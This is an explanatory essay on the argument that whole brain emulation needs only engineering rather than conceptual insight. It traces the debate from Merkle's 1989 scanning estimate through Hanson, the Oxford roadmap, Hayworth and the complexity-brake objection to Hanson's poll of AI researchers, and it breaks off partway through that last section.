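# The argument that copying a brain needs engineering rather than insight

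## What brain emulation is, and what it means to need engineering rather than insight

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model of its parts and their connections, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. If the copy were faithful enough, it would behave as the original would have. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal, and Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, allowed that it may not be feasible even in theory.

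Since about 1990 a small group of writers, including the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the economist Robin Hanson, has argued that emulation has an advantage over other routes to human-level machine intelligence. Supporters say that copying a brain takes only known techniques of microscopy, image tracing and computer simulation, used on a far larger scale. They think building an intelligent program from scratch takes either discoveries that nobody can schedule or a very long accumulation of small improvements. They conclude that the arrival of emulation is easier to forecast than the arrival of a program built from scratch, and that emulation might come first.

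The competing approach is engineered AI, which is software that people design or train without copying anyone's brain. Some writers call it de novo AI, and Hanson calls it "usual AI". He calls a single brain emulation an "em". Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, describes a "neuromorphic AI" whose programmers take a few working principles from the brain and ignore the rest of its biology. This still counts as engineered AI because it doesn't copy an individual brain.

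### What there is to copy

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and, when the combined input is strong enough, fires a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre. A synapse is the junction where that pulse affects the next neuron, usually through the release of a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes it, which is a large part of how a brain learns. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026), a memo that assesses emulation as a tool for AI safety.

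A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Neuroscientists have complete connectomes for a roundworm and for adult fruit flies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) records that they have mapped pieces of about a cubic millimetre for mice and humans. A connectome doesn't show what each cell does with the signals it receives, so an emulation also needs component models, which are rules for how one small part of the brain changes state and responds to its inputs. A simple component model of a neuron adds up the inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A more elaborate one tracks the flow of ions through channels in the cell's membrane.

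The word "emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a system by its state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* that also depends on the input *I*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), with output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other if it also follows the same internal rule for changing state, apart from a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, an emulation may drift from its original and still succeed, as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done.

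Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a memory, whereas a true emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. Emulation starts from brain tissue rather than behaviour because a record such as a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

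### Scanning, interpreting and running

Scanning is one of three capabilities that Sandberg and Bostrom say emulation needs. The standard approach destroys the brain. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every section under an electron microscope.

The images then have to become a model. Software lines up the sections and decides which points in them belong to which neuron, a step called segmentation. People or other programs then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. Further steps locate the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate quantities such as the strength of each connection. The result is a database of parts, with a component model for each.

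Running the model means applying those rules to every part, moment after moment, on a computer with enough memory and speed. The emulation also needs at least a rough simulated body, and probably some surroundings, since a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to and no way to act.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, into recording activity in living brains, mapping brain structure, and emulation with a body. Mapping includes both scanning and interpretation. They say recording is needed because wiring alone does not show how often neurons fire or how their synapses behave, and because nobody could check whether the finished model works without it. The component models therefore have to come largely from experiments on living tissue, however good the scan of the dead brain is.

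### The objection from flight

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler points out that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning birds. Water filters are not scanned kidneys, the Hoover Dam is not a copy of a beaver's dam, and submarines do not much resemble fish. In each case, nature showed that something was possible and engineers found their own way to do it. Tyler expects the same with intelligence. He thinks the brain is a badly designed tangle that would take enormous effort to duplicate. He predicts that engineered AI will exist well before anyone can manage it, and that few people will want to try by then.

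Supporters of emulation can accept much of this. An engineered mind might well be simpler and cheaper to build than a copied one, but it would come first only if somebody knew what to build. Aircraft designers could measure the lift on a wing to tell a promising shape from a poor one. The two sides dispute whether AI researchers have anything equivalent. Tyler's list also omits every biological function that engineers have so far failed to match, so it overstates how reliably design beats copying.

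The record is still some evidence, so anyone who thinks intelligence will break the pattern needs to explain why. Their explanation is that people do not understand intelligence well enough to design it, but may understand the brain's parts well enough to copy them.

1. A full scan of a brain, together with accurate component models for every kind of part in it, is enough to make software that behaves as that brain would.
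2. Scans and component models (and the computers to run them) will become good enough if people go on scaling up methods that already work.
3. Engineered AI has no comparable path, because nobody can list the steps that remain.
4. Emulation is therefore the more predictable route to human-level machine intelligence.
5. It may therefore arrive first.

The argument depends largely on the idea that copying a brain does not require an account of how it thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom separate functional understanding, which is knowing why a piece of cortex is arranged as it is, from knowledge of the parts and their rules. A team could in principle know all the parts and rules with little functional understanding. In the interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science writer John Horgan asked Hanson how engineers could emulate a brain that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that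 they need only know how each type of cell processes signals. He compared the task to moving an old program onto a new computer, and said the necessary technologies would probably be good enough within roughly a century. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, summarises Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as expecting incremental progress to produce them by very roughly the middle of this century.

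Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some functional understanding in practice, both to decide which data to collect and to test the result. They also assume scale separation, meaning that the brain's workings below some level of detail can be left out without changing its behaviour. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum 2022), a philosopher's critique of emulation, repeats the familiar claim that the technology need not wait for a conceptual breakthrough. A footnote adds that this assumes neuroscience can understand the connectome without one. Mandelbaum thinks the path to emulation is much less clear if the chemistry inside and around neurons matters as well as the wiring. The assumption that neuroscience needs no breakthrough is the weakest point of the reply, because a missing idea about how neurons work would delay emulation just as a missing idea about intelligence would delay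 engineered AI.

### Telling engineering from insight

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, sort forecasts by whether the goal needs "grind" (hard work and money) or "insight" (a new and unexpected idea). People forecast grind fairly well. Even video games, which take plenty of creative work, tend to come out near their announced dates. Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture.

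Their distinction suggests working tests. A task counts as engineering if a method for it already works at a smaller scale, and if we can measure how far the method falls short and estimate, even roughly, what closing the gap would take. A task needs insight if nobody can say what is missing. By that standard, engineered AI as Armstrong and Sotala saw it in 2012 was in a worse position than the Riemann hypothesis, because AI researchers did not know which insights they lacked, whereas mathematicians know exactly which statement they have to prove.

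Scanning passes all the tests. One recent method, expansion microscopy, swells brain tissue with a gel until features the size of a synapse are visible under an ordinary light microscope. djbinder extrapolates from a demonstration that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, and estimates that a human brain would take one microscope about 900,000 years. Faster optics already exist at lower resolution. If someone can combine them with the same tissue preparation, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion. These estimates could be well off, but other people can check them and revise them as instruments improve, which they could not do with a guess about a missing idea.

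The case is weaker for component models. The biophysics of how a neuron responds over milliseconds is well established, but djbinder regards the rules by which neurons and synapses change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. One way to find these rules is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to read out their molecular state. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave open which biological details a faithful emulation must include, and call the question "strictly empirical". This looks like ordinary laboratory science, where researchers know how to proceed but cannot say how long it will take. It is more tractable than waiting for an unknown idea, but harder than building a few thousand more microscopes.

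Armstrong and Sotala write that forecasts of brain emulation are among the few to make a convincing case for grind alone. Their claim fits the scanning better than the modelling, and they left the detailed analysis of those forecasts to a later paper.

"Breakthrough" is also an ambiguous word in this debate. Bostrom writes that emulation would need "very sophisticated technologies, but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". According to *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article released alongside the 2025 report, human-scale emulation depends on continued technological breakthroughs as well as an effort to industrialise neuroscience. The two statements are compatible, since a much faster microscope would be a technological breakthrough but would involve no new theory of the mind. Still, a method that works on a tiny tissue sample may need several inventions before it works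 on a whole brain, and inventions are harder to schedule than purchases of existing equipment.

### Two different claims about engineered AI

Supporters give two reasons for thinking that engineered AI lacks a path like this, and the two do not fit together well. The breakthrough premise is that general AI needs conceptual discoveries whose number and timing nobody can predict. Sandberg and Bostrom lean toward this premise when they say that AI, unlike emulation, offers no "clear metric" of how far off success is. Hanson's slow-progress premise is that AI advances by many small steps, at a rate that puts human-level AI centuries away. He supports this with an informal poll of researchers about progress in their own subfields.

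A toy calculation shows how much the chance of early success depends on whether AI needs one insight or many engineering steps. Suppose human-level AI needs a single discovery, equally likely to come in any year, with an average wait of 50 years. The chance of making it is then about 2% in the next year and 18% within ten years. Now suppose AI needs a thousand small steps, one after another, each with its own random wait, and the total still averages 50 years. The short and long waits mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only about a year and a half, and the chance of finishing within ten years is almost zero.

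If an emulation project were certain to succeed in exactly 40 years, it would almost certainly arrive before AI that needs the thousand steps. But AI that needs the one discovery would arrive before emulation with a probability of about 55%, even though its average date is ten years later. So under the breakthrough premise, emulation can be far more predictable than engineered AI and still be less likely to arrive first. Its predictability supports the claim that it "may arrive first" only in the weak sense that it has some chance of doing so. To argue that emulation will probably arrive first, a supporter needs the slow-progress premise or a very long expected wait for the discoveries.

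If researchers can measure the rate of AI progress and extrapolate it over centuries, as the slow-progress premise requires, then engineered AI has a metric too, and emulation is not the only route that can be forecast. A single unexpected idea that soon took AI to human level would refute the slow-progress premise but be consistent with the breakthrough premise. Rapid, steady gains from scaling up methods that already worked would count against both.

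Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, predicts that the first human brain emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. In the passage djbinder quotes, Schons says the date could be off by 20 to 50 years. djbinder accepts that scanning a human brain is feasible but expects engineered AI to arrive first, probably within five to ten years.

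A known cost also does not mean that anyone will pay it. Tyler doubts that they will, because an emulation that does not yet work has no applications to attract funding. Bostrom thinks work towards emulation would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind, so investment in emulation, the more predictable route, would also advance its rival. He declined to say which route would succeed first.

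## 1989 to 2012: copying a brain as porting software, then as a list of tasks

Ralph Merkle's *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), a technical report for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was an early attempt to estimate the cost of scanning a human brain. Merkle wrote that a complete analysis of the brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". He expected the price to fall below a billion dollars within ten to twenty years, and thought the analysis should cost no more than other major scientific projects, such as sequencing the human genome.

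The largest reconstructions at the time covered a few hundred neurons. People traced them by eye, section by section, and no one had fully automated the work for nerve tissue. Merkle proposed a 100-micron cube of brain tissue (a tenth of a millimetre on each side) as a reasonable target for automatic analysis, and thought reaching it would take perhaps a decade. A human brain has the volume of more than a billion such cubes, so a billion-dollar budget would leave less than a dollar for each.

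He expected cheaper electronics to make up much of the difference. His forecast left out major technological breakthroughs and assumed that computing would keep getting at least a hundred times cheaper every decade. Raw images of a whole brain would fill about 10²² bits, which he thought was probably more than anyone could store within twenty years. He therefore wanted computers to analyse the images as they came off the microscopes and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, recording its type, branches and synapses. He allowed 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, for a total of 10¹⁷ bits, 100,000 times less than the images. Optical tape already on the market could hold that much for under $100 million. His synapse count was also high, about six times the more recent figure of 170 trillion.

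Merkle considered image analysis the most challenging part. He was confident that computers would eventually manage it, because neurologists could already trace neurons by eye, but he conceded that this reasoning did not show whether "eventually" meant a few years or a few centuries. He likewise believed that somebody would create AI one day, because the existence of brains shows that intelligence is possible, but he could not say when. He quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who thought it might take 500 years or might be just around the corner.

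In 1989, automatic tracing of neurons, the hardest step in scanning, was in much the same position as AI itself. There was proof that it was possible, but no date for when it would be achieved. The main difference was that tracing had partly worked, as programs had followed single neurons through several sections while a person watched for mistakes. Automatic tracing is also a problem in computer vision, a branch of AI, so the plan to copy a brain depended from the start on some progress in the rival field.

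Merkle wanted the map for medicine and basic science, and was not yet proposing to run the copy. He suggested that studying natural brains might reveal the principles of intelligence faster than rediscovering them from scratch. He said little about how to recover the electrical behaviour of cells from images, because covering it properly would have doubled the length of his paper, but he gave some grounds for hope. Synapses that excite the next cell look different from those that inhibit it, and one researcher had found that the same synapse looked different in trained and untrained sea snails. Stains that stick to a single kind of molecule could show where particular ion channels lie.

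### Porting a program that nobody understands

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) cited Merkle's report and considered what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design intelligent software. Hanson's impression from nine years in AI research was that designing intelligence is one of the hardest design tasks people face, though he noted that many researchers disagreed. He imagined that computers would reach the raw power of a human brain while programmers still had no idea how to use it. By then, neuroscientists would know how small parts of the brain behave, and technicians could take a brain apart and record every part and connection. Together, these advances would make it possible to create an "upload", which he later called an "em".

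Hanson compared copying a brain to porting software, which means moving an existing program to a new machine or language instead of rewriting it. Programmers can port a program without understanding it if they understand the language it is written in.

Suppose a firm depends on a payroll program from the 1980s. Nobody can explain how it works, and the computer it runs on is failing. An engineer copies the contents of the old machine's memory onto a new computer, byte for byte, then writes an emulator, a program containing a table of what each instruction did on the old processor. Three instructions might be to load the number at address 20, add the number at address 21, and store the result at address 22. If the first two addresses hold 1,500 and 200, the emulator writes 1,700 at address 22. The numbers might be a salary and a bonus, but the engineer doesn't need to know that. After enough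 of these steps, the new computer prints the same payslips as the old one.

The engineer needed an accurate copy of the memory and a correct table of instructions. In Hanson's scheme, the scan provides the copy by recording which units the brain contains, what state they are in and how they connect. The component models serve as the table of instructions by giving the rule for how each kind of unit responds to its inputs.

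The comparison makes emulation look easier than it is in some respects. A manual lists the old processor's instructions, a few hundred at most, but researchers have to work out the rules for neurons by experiment, as an engineer would with an undocumented chip. The chip's designers also made sure that small changes in voltage would not turn a 0 into a 1, so an emulator can ignore the electronics. Nobody designed the brain so that its low-level details could be ignored in this way. Brain activity also changes the synapses that carry it, so the table would have to include the rules of learning. However, brains tolerate some faults better than programs do, since people can lose some neurons without noticing, while a single wrong byte can crash a program.

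Hanson gave two reasons to think that good enough component models exist. One is that ordinary physics and chemistry are finite and local. A small unit, perhaps a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, has a limited number of relevant states, and only its immediate surroundings act on it directly. Some rule must therefore link its present state and inputs to its next state, and researchers can look for that rule without studying the rest of the brain. Hanson thought the physicist Roger Penrose was extremely unlikely to be right in suggesting that non-local effects from quantum gravity play an important part in the brain.

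His other reason is that brain states are stable under small disturbances. Without such stability, a model would have to be perfect to work. But brains keep working through slight changes in temperature and chemistry, so a model that is slightly wrong about each unit should still produce the right general behaviour.

Hanson's concession that the model "may be hard to find" is important. A synapse that differed from others in only thirty yes-or-no features would have more than a billion possible states. Nobody could test them all, so researchers would have to find a simpler pattern in the behaviour. Hanson's two reasons make it likely that a rule exists, but they don't indicate how long the search would take.

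The stability argument also needs some care because, as Sandberg and Bostrom later pointed out, even a system of three neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until they dominate. Their looser standard for emulation, which allows some drift from the original, requires only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. This is reasonable, but it works best for errors in random directions. If a model made every synapse strengthen slightly too fast, the error could be smaller than the noise at any given moment and still badly distort the emulation's memories after a year.

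Hanson expected some models to be not quite good enough, for instance because they got the hormonal control of emotion wrong, and thought most of these would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He thought a working upload could earn money even with crude senses and hands, in trades such as mathematics or writing novels, so he expected investors to pay for the technology. Most of the essay is about what an economy of copied workers would be like, which was also the subject of his 2016 book.

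### The Oxford roadmap

Fourteen years after Hanson described his scenario, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to turn it into a research plan. The plan grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, whose participants included Merkle, Hanson and the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft and accepted that discussion of a purely theoretical technology like brain emulation can easily become hand-waving. To guard against that, they adopted Nick Szabo's proposal that anyone who designs an untested technology should list its assumptions and the experiments that could prove them wrong.

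They also wanted a way to forecast the technology, and complained that AI has no clear metric of distance from success. For each level of detail at which someone might model a brain, they estimated the scanning resolution, storage and computing power required. Combined with price trends, these estimates give the earliest date at which a project could afford an emulation at that level. Nothing similar existed for AI, because nobody knew what an intelligent program would have to contain. But the brain estimates don't predict when neuroscientists will have adequate models of the brain's components.

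Success could mean several things, so the authors defined a series of levels:

| Level | Achievement | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and parts list combined, object by object |
| 3 | Functional emulation | Basic brain activity, such as a waking state or deep sleep |
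| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and ability to learn |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role | Ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity | A true continuation of the original person |

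Sandberg and Bostrom regarded the parts list, scan and database as useful milestones but not as emulations. They concentrated on levels 1 to 5 and mostly set aside the sixth group, which they considered poorly understood and hard to test. Level 4 would be enough for the argument about machine intelligence, because a copy that had lost its original's memories but could learn anything a person can learn would still be a human-level mind in software. Hanson's economic predictions depend on level 6a, because they require copies that employers would pay for.

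The technical work falls into two phases. In the first, researchers develop the basic methods and find out how much detail an emulation needs. This phase ends with a mostly automated pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a working simulation. In the second, they apply the pipeline to larger and larger brains, perhaps starting with a worm and moving through insects and mice to humans. One proposed test is to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembers the training.

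The claim that emulation only requires scaling up known techniques fits the second phase well, but not the first, which was far from complete in 2008 and included open scientific questions. For example, researchers did not know how much of a synapse's behaviour they could infer from electron microscope images, which show fine structure but little of the chemistry.

The authors saw no single technology that had to come before all the others, so work could proceed on many at once. The computer industry would improve processors and memory regardless of what happened to emulation, and ordinary research budgets would pay for microscopes and neuron models, though less reliably. A few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and inferring functional properties from images, had little use outside large-scale brain mapping and emulation. The authors considered these the hardest to forecast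 because few researchers worked on them.

### How much understanding the plan requires

In a section headed "Little need for whole-system understanding", Sandberg and Bostrom argued that copying a brain does not require a theory of how it thinks. They listed this among their formal assumptions as "non-organicism". Their example was rhythmic firing across groups of neurons, which some scientists think binds separate sensations into a single perception. If that theory is right, and the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct simulation of those properties will produce the rhythms even if the programmers don't know the theory.

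Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged in the same section that emulation still needs some functional understanding, to select the data and test the result. They expected a successful project to end up with a broad understanding of low-level processes and a partial understanding of higher ones, but far short of a full explanation of the mind.

Their advice on which brain tissue to study first illustrates the problem. Neuroscientists have studied cortical columns (small vertical groups of cells in the cortex) for decades, but still lack a good account of their inputs, outputs and function. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that this could make it very hard to develop emulation methods using these columns. They preferred the retina, where the input is light and scientists have a fair idea of what the circuit does with it.

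They also noted that extra money helps less with gaps in understanding than with shortages of equipment. A rich investor can speed up slow scanning by buying more microscopes, but more microscopes may not help explain why a simulated circuit falls silent when the real one keeps firing. The need for functional understanding therefore matters in principle and could also delay the work.

Making a model more detailed partly avoids this problem, because a more detailed model requires less understanding. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but membranes are more complicated, and the functions of whole brain areas are more complicated still. A team that couldn't find a simple rule for a synapse could try to simulate its chemistry instead. The simulation would need far more computing power and far more data from the scan, and at the finest levels it may be impossible.

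### Scale separation and the resolution of the scan

Every version of the plan assumes scale separation. When two kinds of process in a system differ greatly in size, speed or energy, the larger or slower one may not depend on the details of the smaller or faster one. In a laser, atoms interact with a light field that oscillates extremely fast, but physicists can predict how the beam's modes (its patterns of vibration) grow and fade without tracking individual atoms. A computer has a similar separation between electric currents and logical operations.

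Turbulent water has no such gap. It contains eddies of every size, from the width of the channel down to less than a millimetre, and each size affects the next. Sandberg and Bostrom say that predicting the large-scale flow therefore requires simulating everything down to the smallest scale. If brains are like this, whole brain emulation is infeasible, at least at any level of detail that leaves out some microscopic activity. Simulations of particular brain processes might still be useful to biologists.

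Some evidence is unfavourable. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron, so very small events can sometimes change behaviour. This rules out treating individual neurons as unimportant, but there could still be a cut-off below the level of the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths could replace the detailed chemistry, or between individual molecules and their concentrations. They expected researchers to settle the matter by trial and error, building models of the same small circuit at several levels of detail and comparing each with the real circuit.

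Scale separation is one of several assumptions that the authors stated openly:

- **Computability.** A computer can in principle calculate whatever the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour.
- **Component tractability.** Researchers can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately.
- **Simulation tractability.** Somebody can build a computer large enough to run the model.
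- **Brain-centredness.** Accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body.

Component tractability is Hanson's "good enough" model under another name, now stated as a claim that could turn out to be false. It differs from scale separation because a clean cut-off might exist at the level of the synapse even if the rule for a synapse is too complicated for anyone to discover.

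In an informal poll, the workshop participants placed the cut-off on a scale of eleven levels of detail, from whole mental functions at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. The consensus was somewhere in levels 4 to 6. A level-4 model tracks which neurons fire and the changing state of their synapses. Level 5 adds the ion channels and voltages of the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of signalling chemicals. Two participants thought a coarser model would do. Two others thought that at least the first emulations might need to model protein complexes, at levels 8 and 9.

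The poll is weak evidence because several of the thirteen participants the roadmap thanks were already known for their interest in emulation, and nobody had an experiment that could distinguish level 4 from level 6. Its value is that it gives the rest of the plan a definite target.

The participants also agreed that models at these levels would require a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The narrowest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so a scan has to resolve a few nanometres to show them clearly. The resolution determines how much data a human brain would produce. One voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, has a volume of

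5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 cubic nanometres, or 1.25 × 10⁻²⁴ cubic metres.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.25 litres, or 1.25 × 10⁻³ cubic metres. Dividing that by the volume of one voxel gives 10²¹ voxels. At one byte per voxel, the data would come to a billion terabytes, or 8 × 10²¹ bits, close to the 10²² bits that Merkle estimated in 1989. Because estimates of the size of the job had hardly changed in two decades, improvements in microscopes and computers could count as measurable progress towards a fairly steady target. This is what supporters mean when they say that emulation has a metric.

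### The Moon as seen from 1961

By 2012 supporters were comparing emulation with the Moon landing as it looked in the early 1960s, when engineers knew that a big enough rocket would work but nobody had built one. *Electron Imaging Technology for Whole Brain Neural Circuit Mapping* (Hayworth, 2012) opens with President Kennedy's speech of May 1961, which committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon within the decade. The only American spaceflight by then had been a short suborbital hop less than a month earlier. Kennedy's advisers were still fairly confident, because they thought the task was mainly an engineering problem and did not need radically new science. Hayworth thought copying a human mind might be in a similar position.

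The closest Hayworth had to a working technology was focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy (FIBSEM). An electron microscope images the face of a block of plastic-embedded tissue. A narrow beam of gallium ions then strips about 10 nanometres off the face, and the microscope images the new surface. Repeating this builds up a 3D image with voxels of about 5 × 5 × 10 nanometres, five times finer in depth than the Oxford workshop had asked for. Hayworth expected software to trace every neuron reliably in images this sharp.

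The ion beam stays in focus over only a short distance, so the method works on samples about 20 microns across. Hayworth therefore set out to cut the brain into pieces of that size without losing tissue at the cuts. An ordinary diamond knife crumples and cracks slices this thick. By trial and error, he found that a knife heated to about 60°C and lubricated with oil produced clean surfaces. He checked the result by photographing the two faces of a cut and following the finest fibres from one to the other.

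For a whole brain, Hayworth sketched machines that would cut the tissue into more than 30 million pillars, each 20 microns wide, 20 microns deep and 180 millimetres long. The pillars would sit on tapes that technicians could distribute among many microscopes. Nobody had yet preserved a whole mammalian brain well enough for this kind of imaging, because the usual chemicals soak properly into blocks of only about a cubic millimetre, but Hayworth thought a solution was likely fairly soon. He also admitted that the full scheme was too large to be practical. He proposed a smaller "Connectome Observatory" with fewer microscopes as a first step, whereas Kennedy had given his engineers nine years to complete the moon landing itself.

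The comparison with Apollo fits imaging fairly well, because Hayworth could state the resolution needed, point to a machine that achieved it, and calculate how much tissue remained. It fits the rest of the project less well. Engineers in 1961 knew the laws of motion and could work out in advance how large a rocket they needed. The equivalent for emulation would be a complete set of component models, and Hayworth's plan assumes "a thorough understanding of the functioning of individual neuron types" from separate experiments on other brains. He treated gaining that understanding as side work, but it could well take longer than the imaging.

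Hayworth also had to explain why a static map of connections would be enough. He relied on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that psychologists have used in hundreds of publications. ACT-R represents a person's knowledge as facts and if-then rules, with one rule firing roughly every tenth of a second. Hayworth inferred that the information unique to each person is mostly digital, and that the brain stores each item redundantly across many synapses as a stable pattern of activity. In a Hopfield network, a simple artificial network that works as a memory, a researcher can calculate all the stored patterns from the table of connection strengths. He thought the same should be possible for a brain, since the size of a synapse in an electron microscope image is a good guide to its strength. Small measurement errors would not matter much as long as the copy settled into the same patterns.

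This argument depends on a theory of what the brain computes. Hayworth used an understanding of brain function to decide which data the scan had to capture, as the Oxford roadmap said emulators would have to. His conclusion may be correct, but ACT-R's success in predicting behaviour supports it only modestly, because very different circuits could produce the same behaviour in a psychology experiment.

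### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published a well-known objection to the inventor Ray Kurzweil in MIT's *Technology Review*. Kurzweil had predicted that a "singularity", a burst of change driven by machines more intelligent than people, would come in about 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch.

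They doubted that scientists would understand the brain in time because of what they called the complexity brake. Each closer look at the brain reveals more variation among its parts, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Faster computers would not help much if the science kept slowing down. They thought duplicating a brain would run into the same difficulty. They said that a complete anatomical diagram of a bird would not be enough to simulate its flight (in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*).

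Kurzweil and others replied within days. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book on the subject and had cited only a 2001 essay. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, addressed the point relevant to emulation, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. This repeats Hanson's porting argument and counters the claim that progress must wait for a science of cognition. It does not answer the bird example, because an engineer with only a diagram lacks both the rules and the theory.

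A supporter of emulation can agree with Allen and Greaves that a diagram is not enough. Hanson, Sandberg and Bostrom, and Hayworth all asked for component models in addition to the map. For a bird, these would cover the stiffness of feathers, the pull of muscles and the behaviour of air. A simulation that combined the map with these models should fly even if its programmers knew nothing about lift. In practice, they would probably need some aerodynamics to notice that they had left out something important or to find out why the simulated bird kept crashing.

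Others thought the remaining work was well under way. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, a student whose research drew on connectomics reported that software from a Harvard and MIT project could reconstruct the wiring of mouse brain tissue with more than 95% accuracy in under five minutes. The student wrote that no engineer on the project expected much trouble in improving on this over the next ten years or so, and saw no reason why the rest would be prohibitively difficult to engineer over the next 25. The student gave the volume of tissue as 10⁻⁷ cubic metres, which must be a mistake, because that is 100 cubic millimetres, about a hundred times the size of the largest pieces mapped by 2025.

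An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive than it sounds. If it meant that a program made the right choice at 95% of the points where it could lose track of a fibre, the program would have less than a 50% chance of following the fibre past fourteen such points, and a long axon has far more. Still, anyone could measure the error rate and see whether it fell from year to year, which makes tracing a poor example of the complexity brake.

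The brake is a more serious problem for the component models. If closer study keeps revealing new kinds of cell and synapse, each with its own rules, the table of instructions in Hanson's analogy keeps growing as researchers try to complete it. Scale separation would limit this problem, because researchers could ignore detail below the cut-off without affecting the emulation. But in 2011 neither side could say where the cut-off was, or how many different rules lay above it.

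## 2012 to 2017: Robin Hanson asks AI researchers how far their subfields have come

The Oxford roadmap gave estimates for emulation but none for engineered AI. Robin Hanson tried to supply some by asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come. Their answers are the main evidence for his premise that AI progress is slow.

Hanson's poll began when he went back to AI, the field he had worked in from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames research centre. In August 2012 he presented a paper at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which specialists in probability had founded when mainstream AI researchers had little interest in their mathematics. The demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges looked at 2,247 video-sentence pairs. They thought the sentence was true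 in 26.7% of them, and that it described something important in the video in 7.9%. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post about the conference, Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" for such a hard problem.

He then guessed that in the areas he knew best, those related to probability, AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. He thought progress had slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Hanson concluded that if these estimates were typical of AI, human-level ability was probably at least a century away at current rates, and might be a great many centuries away. For the next five years he asked researchers he met the same question and added their answers to the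 post.

### The question and its two rules

Hanson asked how far a subfield had come "in last twenty years, compared to how far we have to go" before its programs matched human abilities. He usually also asked whether progress had sped up. He put the question in conversation, so the wording probably varied. A later survey spelled it out with three points: *A* is where the subfield stood at the start of the period, *B* is where it stands now, and *C* is where it would need to be for software to do the subfield's tasks about as well as people. The fractional-progress estimate is then

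*f* = (*B* − *A*) / (*C* − *A*).

Suppose a researcher began working on machine translation in 1993 and thinks that by 2013 the field had closed a tenth of the gap between the 1993 programs and a competent human translator. Her estimate is 10%, no matter how good those programs were.

Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Someone who joined three years ago has seen only a small part of its history, and may have joined because the field was doing unusually well.

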